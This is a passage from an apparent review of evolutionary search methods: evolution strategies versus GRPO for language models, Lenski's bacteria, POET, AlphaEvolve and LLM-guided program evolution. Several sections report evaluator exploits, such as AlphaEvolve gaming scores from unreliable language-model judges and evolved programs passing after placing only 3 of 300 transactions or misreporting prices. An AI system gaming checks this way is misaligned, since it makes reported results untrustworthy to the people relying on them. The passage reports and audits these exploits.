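A weight change that doesn't affect a model's Countdown accuracy may still affect its performance on other tasks. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tested it throughout training on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. Under ES, Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, ending about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level. They attributed the decline under ES to the size of its weight changes, which were about a thousand times as large as GRPO's in their runs.

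That experiment used one model, one training task and one test of older abilities. Hoy and colleagues got mixed results on two general tests after training on all four tasks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, ES lowered the score by 3.7 points and GRPO raised it by 0.8. On a test of following instructions, ES raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3. In their single run with a Llama model, Countdown accuracy under ES reached 37.4% and then fell to 20.3% as the model trained on the other three tasks, whereas under GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

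Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), who work in the same company laboratory as Qiu and as Dailey and colleagues, defended ES in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*. In one of their runs, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 steps and then returned to its original level, which suggests drift more than permanent loss. They also found that GRPO can cause forgetting. In one case, training with it on logic puzzles considerably reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics.

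Their best evidence comes from changing the drift on purpose. According to the random-walk formula, a larger population should reduce it. So should a correction that pulls every weight a little way back towards its original value after each step. They tried both while training on Countdown:

| Setting | Change on Countdown | Average change on six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies | +45.3 | −5.2 |
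| 128 copies | +48.6 | −0.6 |
| 256 copies | +48.4 | +0.3 |
| 30 copies, weights pulled back (version 1) | +44.3 | −0.9 |
| 30 copies, weights pulled back (version 2) | +43.8 | −1.0 |

Each row is an average of three runs, and the runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points for the −5.2. The pattern still fits the explanation well, and the pull adds almost no computation. The results also contradict Abdi and colleagues on one point, because they suggest that the size of the weight change is a bad guide to the harm it does. Even with the pull, the ES weights ended more than ten times as far from the start as GRPO's, but the model's behaviour on the other tasks changed about as much as it did with GRPO.

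Ba and colleagues, who belong to neither group, also found large drift without broad forgetting, and suspect that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted a small training set. But forgetting also occurs outside language models. In *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (2026), simulated robots trained with plain ES on a series of walking tasks severely forgot the earlier ones, and revisiting old tasks during training reduced the forgetting. ES with a small population and no correction can cause forgetting in some settings, so anyone who wants to keep a model's other abilities should test for it and not rely on the average.

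### Does ES solve more problems?

Several studies from 2026 find that models trained with evolution and with gradient methods differ in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. This suggests that the methods differ by more than irrelevant noise, and the difference may matter for discovery. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@32. A model with a 10% chance on every problem scores 10% on pass@1 but 97% on pass@32. The second model is much more useful to someone who can check answers automatically.

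GRPO tends to make a model more like the first kind. It raises the probability of answers that already succeed, and rare correct answers can disappear. Ba and colleagues tested whether ES avoids this, giving both methods the same amount of computation. They trained three models on school mathematics and a fourth on harder problems, then averaged the results over several tests:

| Model | Before: pass@1 / pass@32 | GRPO | ES |
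|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (harder problems) | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO is better at single answers in every row, and ES is better with 32 attempts, by a modest 0.9 to 3.4 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, ES had almost no effect on pass@32 and slightly lowered pass@1, so it kept its coverage mainly by learning very little.

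*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the laboratory that developed the method, addresses that objection by counting individual problems. It compares an original 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with its trained versions on three sets of problems. The version trained with ES solved 84 problems that the original had failed and failed 24 that the original had solved, so ES had taught the model something. For the version trained with reinforcement learning, the figures were 52 and 106. ES had the same advantage in models of up to 32 billion parameters. However, the versions trained with reinforcement learning in this part of the study were public models made by other teams, so their training differed in more than the method.

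Ba and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the advantage. Suppose one copy always solves a problem and another never does. One attempt from each is certain to produce a correct answer, whereas two attempts from a single model with a 50% success rate produce one only 75% of the time. Because ES does not keep its copies, the argument applies to the final model only if the weighted average preserves their combined strengths, which Ba and colleagues have to assume.

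The cause may be simpler. In Qiu and colleagues' implementation, which Hayes and colleagues also used, each copy gives only its most likely answer during training. Once that answer is correct, raising its probability further does not increase the reward, so ES is not pushed to make the alternatives less likely. GRPO samples its answers at random, so its expected reward does rise as the alternatives become less likely. Training ES on randomly sampled answers could distinguish between the two explanations.

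Pass@k counts problems with at least one correct answer, so ten different proofs of a theorem count the same as one proof repeated ten times. These results therefore do not show that ES finds more *distinct* correct solutions.

The methods also combine fairly well. Ba and colleagues trained the model in the last row with ES and then with GRPO, keeping the total number of updates the same. It scored 52.3% on pass@1, close to GRPO alone, and 79.2% on pass@32, slightly above ES alone.

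### The same argument in structural engineering

Engineers working on topology optimisation had a similar dispute long before anyone applied evolutionary methods to language models. In topology optimisation, a program works out where to put material in a part, such as a bracket, to make it as stiff as possible for its weight. The program divides the available space into small cells, each either solid or empty.

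Most engineers let each cell take intermediate densities during the search, as Krenn and colleagues did with their mirrors. A single simulation of the part then provides nearly everything needed to calculate how its stiffness depends on every cell. In *On the usefulness of non-gradient approaches in topology optimization*, Ole Sigmund (2011) argued that evolutionary methods are therefore a waste of effort on such problems. Gradient methods could handle thousands or millions of cells with a few hundred simulations, while published gradient-free methods needed orders of magnitude more simulations even for very coarse designs.

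In *Evolutionary Black-Box Topology Optimization* (2020), a reply to Sigmund, Guirguis, Aulig and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of evolutionary methods but see a use for them on problems that suit gradients badly, such as those with strong nonlinearity, many conflicting objectives or many separate optima. The two positions are compatible because Sigmund's criticism applies to problems that gradient methods already solve well. On those problems, one simulation supplies thousands of exact derivatives, and a better evolutionary algorithm would not remove that advantage.

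The success of ES on language models doesn't refute Sigmund either. GRPO also has to estimate the value of its answers by sampling, so it has no exact gradient of the score to follow. ES and GRPO are therefore much more evenly matched than evolutionary and gradient methods are in structural design.

### When derivatives help, and what is left of evolution

If the score is differentiable, derivatives are very hard to beat. Hoy and colleagues estimate that running a language model forwards and then backwards to get derivatives takes three times as much computation as running it forwards alone. Thirty ES copies therefore use as much computation as ten exact gradients on the same examples, but produce only one very noisy estimate of the gradient.

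Evolution strategies (ES) are useful when derivatives are unavailable, as with whole-number weights or a simulator whose internals the designer can't see. ES also uses less memory because it doesn't store the intermediate results that a backward pass requires, and its copies can run on separate machines that exchange little more than their scores. On a rough landscape, where the exact slope reflects tiny bumps, the smoothed slope that ES estimates can be a better guide.

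Smoothing the score by averaging it over nearby designs does not help much with deception. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, robots that followed the score ended up in dead ends far larger than the bumps that smoothing removes, so they would end up there with an averaged score too. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that the random walk in evolution strategies (ES) might carry the search out of local optima that trap gradient methods, but they leave this for future experiments.

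This kind of ES lacks most of what people associate with evolution. NEAT and MAP-Elites keep different designs for many generations, whereas the 30 copies of a language model are all variations on the same parent, last for a single step and leave no descendants. They serve as sample points for one search. Hoy and colleagues' finding that the two solutions are connected therefore applies to two ways of optimising from the same starting point. None of these experiments kept a lasting population of different language models, so they don't show what one would find.

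## Measurements of what more computation adds

When people say that a search keeps improving as it runs, they may mean any of three things, which can happen independently: its best score is still rising, it is still producing new kinds of design, or its best design is getting better on tests the search never used.

Suppose a search writes programs that answer yes-or-no questions, and every program only guesses, so its true accuracy is 50%. The evaluator scores each program on 625 questions, so luck typically moves a score by about two percentage points. The search reports the program with the highest score:

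| Programs tried, all different | Average best score | Accuracy of the winner on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.1% | 50% |
| 100 | 55.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 56.5% | 50% |

The score and the number of designs can both rise without the designs working any better in use. Conversely, an engineer who refines one antenna by gradient descent may improve its score and its performance in the field without producing a second design.

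### A long run with 21 records

*EVIL* (Berghaus, 2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to evolve short programs that predict coming events, such as a taxi driver's next pick-ups and drop-offs. In each iteration, a language model proposed a change to a program. Ordinary runs lasted 100 iterations, but one lasted 800. That run reached a new best score 21 times on the validation data, which the search used for scoring, and its final program had grown to roughly 400 lines.

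Luck alone would not produce that many records. If the 800 programs had been independent draws from the same distribution, the nth would have had a 1 in n chance of being the best so far, and the expected number of records would have been 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/800, or about seven. The search was evidently building on its earlier programs. But the extra complexity brought only tiny gains on the validation data and hardly any on the test data. The figures below are errors in predicting the next five events, so lower is better.

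| Test data | Five 100-iteration runs, mean ± standard deviation | The 800-iteration run |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | 4.08 ± 0.13 | 4.06 |
| Taobao shopping | 10.28 ± 0.33 | 9.93 |
| Stack Overflow badges | 11.87 ± 0.15 | 11.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 11.36 ± 0.25 | 11.36 |
| Retweets | 15.57 ± 0.07 | 15.40 |

On four of the datasets the long run is within about one standard deviation of the ordinary runs, and on retweets it is slightly better. Berghaus suspects that the validation set was too small and noisy to separate similar programs, and that a five-minute time limit may have excluded some slower but better ones. There was only one long run, so a second might have given a different result.

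Noisy scoring does more damage when the search keeps only the winner. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied searches for agent scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to answer one question. They used a mathematics competition's 2024 questions for validation and its 2025 questions for the final test. The winning scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10% from validation to test. The 2025 questions were probably harder, since a simple majority vote among several answers also lost about 5%. But when Gideoni and colleagues ran the winners again on the 2024 questions, ten times instead of three, their accuracy was lower than the search had recorded, so part of the original score had been luck.

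### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

The longest record of a rising score comes from Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), in which 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have lived in the same constant environment for more than 75,000 generations. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, until the glucose runs out. The researchers freeze a sample every 500 generations so they can later thaw old bacteria and grow them in competition with new ones. The score is fitness, the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates.

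Biologists used to expect populations in a constant environment to stop improving. In *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007) wrote that the most consistent result of more than two decades of experimental evolution was a fitness plateau in such environments.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared two curves that an earlier study had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

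- *Bounded model*: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431)
- *Power law*: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

The bounded curve never exceeds a fitness of 1.7007, and it makes half its total gain in the first 4,431 generations. The power law has no ceiling, but its growth keeps slowing. After many generations, a tenfold increase in the number of generations multiplies fitness by only about 1.24.

Both curves fit the observed data well, so prediction is a better test. According to the LTEE website, a power law fitted only to the first 20,000 generations accurately predicts fitness up to generation 50,000, while the bounded model consistently predicts too little. Lenski and colleagues then extended the test to generation 60,000, with more than 1,100 competitions between samples from nine of the populations and a common reference strain:

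| Generations | Gain predicted by bounded model | Gain predicted by power law | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Whole period | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

Only the second row is a true forecast, because the curves were fitted to data up to generation 50,000. The power law was much closer there, and it erred by predicting too little improvement. Lenski and colleagues conclude that the data do not support a model with an upper bound. That conclusion is a little strong, because the data count heavily against a ceiling of 1.70, but a bounded curve that approaches a higher ceiling more slowly might fit just as well.

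The distinction hardly matters in practice. If the power law holds, the bacteria will take about 286,000 generations, or 119 years of daily transfers, to reach twice the ancestor's fitness, and about 8,500 years to reach three times.

The gains shrink partly because helpful mutations become scarcer. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) inserted a piece of DNA into every gene in turn, in both the ancestor and bacteria from generation 50,000, and measured the effect on fitness. The share of insertions that were harmful had changed little, but the share that were beneficial had declined sharply. The set of beneficial insertions also changed quickly as the bacteria evolved. Insertions mostly disable genes, so the experiment reveals less about mutations that subtly adjust a gene, and those may have become important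 later.

A given mutation also tends to help fitter bacteria less. The 2023 review *Epistasis and evolution* reports this pattern in many experiments with microbes. Lenski's group combined it with competition between lineages carrying different helpful mutations in a model that produces a power law. The model shows that the slowdown doesn't require the hard landscapes Kaznatcheev proposed, though it doesn't rule them out.

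All of this concerns the score. The most striking new ability in the experiment, growing on the citrate in the medium, evolved in only one of the 12 populations. The nine in the table never acquired it and kept getting fitter anyway. (Lenski and colleagues had to leave out the citrate population because its new diet made the standard fitness test unsuitable.)

### POET and the number of problems solved

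The bacteria face one fixed problem. A search that is supposed to keep producing new kinds of design may need new problems as well, and Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built an algorithm that invents them. Its problems are two-dimensional obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground, and its solutions are neural networks that control a two-legged walker. Each course has its own network, called an agent. POET starts with an easy course and an untrained agent, then repeats these steps:

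1. It makes random changes to courses whose agents are doing well. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current agents and adds the most novel of the rest. When there are too many active courses, the oldest go into an archive.
2. It trains every agent on its own course with evolution strategies.
3. It regularly tries agents on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident agent, a copy of the visitor takes over.

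POET solved courses that could not be solved by training on them from scratch with evolution strategies, or by training on a series of courses that gradually approached the hard one. Transfers between courses were essential, so an agent's best preparation was sometimes a different problem rather than an easier version of the same one. Similarly, the fastest cart in the MAP-Elites example descended from a slow one.

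A short list of numbers, such as stump height and gap width, described each of the original courses and determined how novel it was. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) argued in *Enhanced POET* that such a system must eventually run out of new courses. They replaced the list with small neural networks, of the kind that draw Picbreeder images, which calculate the height of the ground at each point.

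They also needed a measure of novelty that would work for any type of course, so they compared how the agents rank on each one. Suppose five agents finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on flat ground, which gives them scores of 0.5, 0.25, 0, −0.25 and −0.5. Agent E walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps. On a course with high stumps, E comes first and the others each drop one place. Four scores change by 0.25 and one by 1, so the distance between the courses is √(4 × 0.25² + 1²), or about 1.12. Two courses that look quite different are at distance zero if the agents finish in the same order on both.

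Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard when POET created them and that an agent later solved. The total levelled off for the original system but kept rising to the end of the run for the enhanced one. This measure is better than counting novelty alone because it excludes courses that are new but impassable, such as random spikes. But it gives a minor variation the same weight as a completely new challenge. The walker's body and the physics of its world also never change, so the enhanced system might have levelled off too in a longer run, much as DeepMind's AdA agent did.

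Some later work measures how new a simulation looks. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) uses a vision-language model to turn each frame of a simulation into a list of numbers, then compares it with every earlier frame:

novelty of frame T = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier frame)

If the closest earlier frame has a similarity of 0.95, the novelty is 0.05. The search looks for simulations with high average novelty. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) has a second model look at a simulation's history and propose what the simulation should turn into next. This raised a similar score by 0.009 ± 0.004 between the first and last rounds. The gain is very small, and the measure doesn't require the simulation to solve anything. Visual novelty is easy to compute for any simulated world, but POET's older count is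 closer to what most people mean by useful new designs. Zhu and Van Roy think the field still lacks a rigorous definition of what it is trying to measure.

### AlphaEvolve with more threads and better models

In the AlphaEvolve experiments of Georgiev and colleagues, most of the programs that the language model rewrote were search procedures rather than programs that constructed a mathematical object directly. Each procedure received the best object found so far and had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. One slow, computationally intensive call to the language model could therefore start millions of trials that each took little computation. Procedures that explored widely tended to score best early in a run, while later the best were those that made fine adjustments.

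AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems, improved it on several, and fell short on some. Georgiev and colleagues think it is best at finding results that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. They do not expect it to succeed on problems that need a deep new idea.

"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" reports tests of AlphaEvolve with 2, 5, 10 and 20 parallel threads, averaged over 100, 40, 20 and 10 runs respectively. The problem was to find a function that makes a certain ratio as small as possible, and the best published value was 1.50992. With 20 threads, AlphaEvolve beat that value much sooner than with 2, but it used more model calls in total. Ten times as many threads therefore made the search less than ten times as fast. A likely reason is that threads running at the same time cannot use results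 the others have not yet produced.

Using a better language model also had mixed effects. On the same problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared 50 runs using a cheap model with 20 using one that cost about 15 times as much per word read and 30 times as much per word written. The cheap model needed roughly twice as many calls, but if the calls were of similar length, it cost a seventh to a fifteenth as much overall. It beat the published value for a few dollars. On a harder problem about Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the expensive model sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheaper one, perhaps because the weaker model's odd suggestions added variety.

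One sentence of advice had a larger effect than any of these changes. In a q × q grid, a Nikodym set is one where every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the set, and the aim is to make the set small. Without help, AlphaEvolve left out a number of points proportional to q log q. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, without saying how. It immediately found much better constructions and eventually matched that figure. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million.

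More search also finds more loopholes. Besides the gaps between checked points described earlier, AlphaEvolve exploited scoring that relied on the answers of cheap, unreliable language models. A longer run gives such an exploit more chances to appear, and selection then spreads it.

### Six times as many attempts

None of these results show that the *evolution* in LLM-guided evolutionary search is what helps. A language model might do as well if it wrote many programs from scratch and somebody kept the best. Researchers often run this comparison, but they usually give both methods the same number of programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, argue that this is unfair because an evolved program costs much more. (A token is a short piece of text, and model providers charge by the token.)

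The analysis used logs from 600 completed runs, covering five tasks, three evolutionary systems and 40 seeds for each combination. Every run had 200 iterations and used the same model, GPT-5-mini. For comparison, the model also wrote 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone. An evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the system and task, while an independent one took 4,000 to 6,000. Evolved programs took more because their prompts include the current program and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run. The tokens used for one evolved program were enough for about six independent ones.

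If each independently sampled program has a 0.1% chance of solving the problem, the chance of at least one success is 18% with 200 attempts (1 − 0.999^200) and 70% with 1,200. An evolutionary search that succeeds in half its 200-program runs would look far better than sampling in the usual comparison, against 200 samples, but clearly worse in one at equal cost, against 1,200.

Extra independent attempts help much less if a solution needs several improvements in a row. Suppose it needs three, each with a 1% chance per attempt. A program generated independently must get all three at once, a one-in-a-million chance, so 1,200 attempts have only a 0.12% chance of producing a solution. A search that keeps each improvement and builds on it has about a 32% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts.

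The results of Oved and colleagues are consistent with this. Each figure below is the best score from evolution divided by the best score from independent sampling, and the ranges cover the three evolutionary systems. The last column gives the same comparison for another model.

| Task | GPT-5-mini, equal programs | GPT-5-mini, equal tokens | Another model, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points in a triangle) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
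| Packing circles in a square | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast (sending data between clouds cheaply) | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Ordering database transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| PRISM (scheduling language-model requests) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5-mini and equal tokens, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and system, and slightly behind in one. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where editing a good program kept improving the result.

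These figures exclude exploits, and finding them changed the results more than anything else did. Before the audit, one system appeared to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06 at ordering transactions. Its best program placed only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator accepted the result. When Oved and colleagues reran the programs and required all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 top-scoring programs all used this exploit. On Cloudcast, the evaluator calculated costs from figures the program supplied, so a program could misreport its prices. Removing one such program lowered a ratio from 1.08 to 1.05. In 22 of 120 runs on PRISM, the best program answered only 2% of requests, but the logs recorded this and the comparison excluded those programs from the start. The evaluators for the two geometry tasks checked the output properly, and the audit found no exploits there.

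Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage of evolution is often an accounting artifact, but their results support this conclusion less than they support the audit. After the audit, evolution was ahead by an average of 9% with equal numbers of programs and 7% with equal tokens. Matching tokens, the fairer comparison, removed about a fifth of an already small advantage.

They also acknowledge that their comparison favours sampling. The comparison had to stop when the pool of independent programs ran out, after about a fifth of the computation that the evolutionary runs had logged. By then sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while evolution was still improving. Evolution's advantage would therefore probably be larger with a bigger budget. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution was ahead by 30% on average, so how much it helps depends on the model as well as the task.

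An important difference can also produce a ratio near 1. If the maximum possible score is only 4% above what sampling finds, a ratio of 1.04 means that evolution has reached the maximum, which may be all that matters to somebody trying to break a mathematical record.

A better archive might make extra computation more useful. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) starts with deliberately varied programs and keeps them in an archive like that of MAP-Elites. A small model makes most of the edits, and a larger one occasionally takes programs from several families and proposes one outside all of them. LEVI got the best score on six of seven systems tasks, at a third to a seventh of the cost of earlier systems' published runs. In tests with the same model and budget, it kept improving after the others had stalled. This suggests that some plateaus come from a loss of variety rather than from the problem itself.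 However, the tasks come from the same collection as Cloudcast and the transaction problem, so the scores need the kind of audit that Oved and colleagues carried out.

### Changing the search space

Gideoni and colleagues tested two simple methods, independent sampling and sequential sampling, against ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. In sequential sampling, the model wrote a batch of programs, was shown a random selection of those that had run without errors, regardless of score, and then wrote another batch. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine, and sequential sampling did so on six. Results for five of the problems are below, along with AlphaEvolve's.

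| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation (the problem used for the thread tests) | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Heilbronn problem | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
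| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

On the uncertainty inequality, every method stopped at the same value, only 0.0002 better than the result mathematicians already had. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions that was also easier to optimise. With the same $20 budget, all three methods they ran reached 0.3482. The new design space improved the result by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as searching the old one had.

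The wording of the prompt also matters. With its standard circle-packing prompt, which contains expert hints, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs. With a plain prompt, it did so in one of three. Three runs are too few for a reliable estimate, but together with AlphaEvolve's improvement on Nikodym sets, they suggest that some apparent gains from a search method really come from information people supply.

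Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the search space matters far more than the algorithm. They add that people usually choose the space, so current systems are open-ended only within those limits. The evidence is good for the uncertainty inequality, where different methods reached the same limit and a new formulation improved the results for all of them. The evidence for a general rule is weaker, because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem and independent sampling did clearly worse than sequential sampling on the Heilbronn problem. Building on earlier programs therefore helped there, as it did for Oved and colleagues.

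With $20 each, none of the three methods came near AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres in 11 dimensions. On the autocorrelation problem, none of them reached the published value of 1.50992, which Georgiev and colleagues beat using AlphaEvolve and a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap model. AlphaEvolve had more expert advice, and its programs worked on improving the best function found so far. It may also have used far more processor time, which the price of the model calls leaves out. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

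## Repeated runs: what stays the same and what changes

A surprising result from a single run could be nearly inevitable or a rare accident, and the most direct way to find out is to run the search again. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying life's tape from an early point, and doubted that anything like humans would evolve again. He thought nobody could do the experiment, but biologists have since done it many times on a small scale, mostly with microbes. Anyone with a search program can do it by changing the random seed.

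Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that Gould described two different experiments. In one, the tape restarts from identical conditions, so only chance can change the outcome. In the other, something small is different at the start, and the question is whether it matters later. Laboratories use three designs:

- *Parallel replay*: identical populations evolve side by side in identical conditions, like the 12 populations of Lenski's long-term experiment.
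- *Analytic replay*: researchers thaw samples from different dates in one population's past and let each evolve again.
- *Historical difference*: populations with different pasts move to the same new environment.

### Separating adaptation, chance and history

In 1995 Michael Travisano and colleagues used the historical-difference design to separate the effects of adaptation, chance and history on a trait. They measured adaptation as the change in the trait's average over all populations, chance as the variation among populations with the same founder, and history as the variation among populations with different founders that remained after allowing for chance.

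Suppose that three robots, A, B and C, learned to walk on different surfaces. An engineer makes three copies of each and trains all nine for speed on sand, each with its own seed. These invented numbers show each robot before training and its three copies afterwards:

| Robot | Speed (cm/s) | Stride (cm) | Foot lift (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 → 9, 10, 11 | 20 → 21, 19, 20 | 5 → 2, 8, 5 |
| B | 6 → 10, 11, 9 | 30 → 30, 31, 29 | 5 → 7, 5, 3 |
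| C | 8 → 11, 9, 10 | 40 → 39, 40, 41 | 5 → 5, 1, 9 |

The rise in average speed from 6 to 10 shows adaptation, and the robots' original differences in speed disappeared. Stride shows the effect of history, because the average did not change and every copy kept roughly the stride of its original. Foot lift shows the effect of chance, because copies of the same robot ended up with very different values.

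Averages of three copies would differ a little even if history had no effect. The foot lifts of copies from one robot have a standard deviation of about 3.1 cm, so the averages would typically vary by 3.1/√3, or about 1.8 cm, by chance. Only variation beyond that can be attributed to history. For stride, chance would give the averages a standard deviation of about 0.6 cm, but the actual figure is 10 cm.

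Travisano's team took one bacterium from each of Lenski's 12 E. coli populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. They used each bacterium to found three new populations, which they grew on a different sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations. The founders differed greatly in fitness on maltose, but their descendants soon had similar fitness.

### How much of the past survives

Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena (2013), in *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, found convergence and history in the same virus. They took 60 lineages of tobacco etch virus that had adapted to different host plants, and passed all of them through tobacco 15 times. How infectious or harmful a lineage had been beforehand then told them almost nothing about how infectious or harmful it was afterwards. (Infectivity on one of the four host plants was an exception.)

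The viruses' genomes retained much more of their evolutionary history than their behaviour did. Of the 94 mutations present when the tobacco phase began, 68 were still there at the end. Another 113 mutations appeared during that phase, and 91% of them were unique to one lineage. The genomes therefore grew further apart while the differences in behaviour mostly disappeared.

Behaviour does not always converge, however. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (Batarseh et al., 2023) describes an experiment on bacteria that had adapted to 42.2 °C through a mutation in one of two genes, *rpoB* or *rho*. Five founders of each type were used to start six populations each, which grew at 19 °C for 1,000 generations. At 19 °C, the *rho* founders averaged 99.0% of the original ancestor's fitness and the *rpoB* founders 95.4%. After the 1,000 generations, the *rho*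 populations were on average 6.4% fitter than the ancestor and the *rpoB* populations only 1.0% fitter, so the gap had not closed. Six of the 30 *rpoB* populations died out, compared with none of the 30 *rho* populations, though all six came from two founders. The two types also adapted to 19 °C through mutations in different sets of genes.

Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 laboratory experiments in 2018. Populations evolving in the same conditions usually reached similar fitness but differed more in other traits and in their DNA. Populations converged less when their founders had been apart for longer or in more different environments. In Lenski's experiment, all 12 populations evolved larger cells and faster growth. The mutations responsible were often in the same genes but rarely identical.

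The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who disagrees with Gould, uses convergence in nature to argue that evolution is predictable in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010). Bacteria and archaea, the two groups of single-celled organisms without a nucleus, evolved rotating tails independently. Such cases show that a design can recur after very different histories, but like the anecdotes from digital evolution, they cannot show how often this happens.

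### Growth on citrate in one population of twelve

The food in Lenski's experiment also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to grow on it. None of the other 11 had done so after 30 years, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018).

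The ability may have needed a single extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or earlier mutations in this population may have made it possible. Restarting evolution with bacteria from different dates can distinguish between these explanations. Bacteria from every date should be equally likely to evolve the ability again if only a rare mutation was needed, but later bacteria should be more likely to do so if earlier mutations mattered.

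Zachary Blount and colleagues reported these restarts in 2008. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) gives the totals and traces the genetics. The restarts used 270 clones, each grown from a single cell, from throughout the population's history. Thirteen clones produced citrate users, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later, so an enabling mutation probably arose more than 10,000 generations before the ability to use citrate.

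Three lineages had coexisted in the population since about that time, and the researchers could assign 12 of the 13 successful clones to one of them:

| Lineage | Clones tested | Clones that produced citrate users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 2 (4%) |
| 2 | 97 | 2 (2%) |
| 3, where the ability first evolved | 37 | 8 (22%) |

This pattern suggests at least two enabling mutations, one before the lineages split and another in lineage 3.

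The final step was a copying error that duplicated a stretch of DNA, placing a gene for importing citrate next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. The original ancestor could grow on citrate, but only poorly, when researchers gave it many copies of this arrangement. The same copies worked far better in a bacterium from lineage 3. The earlier mutations therefore made the arrangement more useful, rather than only making the copying error more likely.

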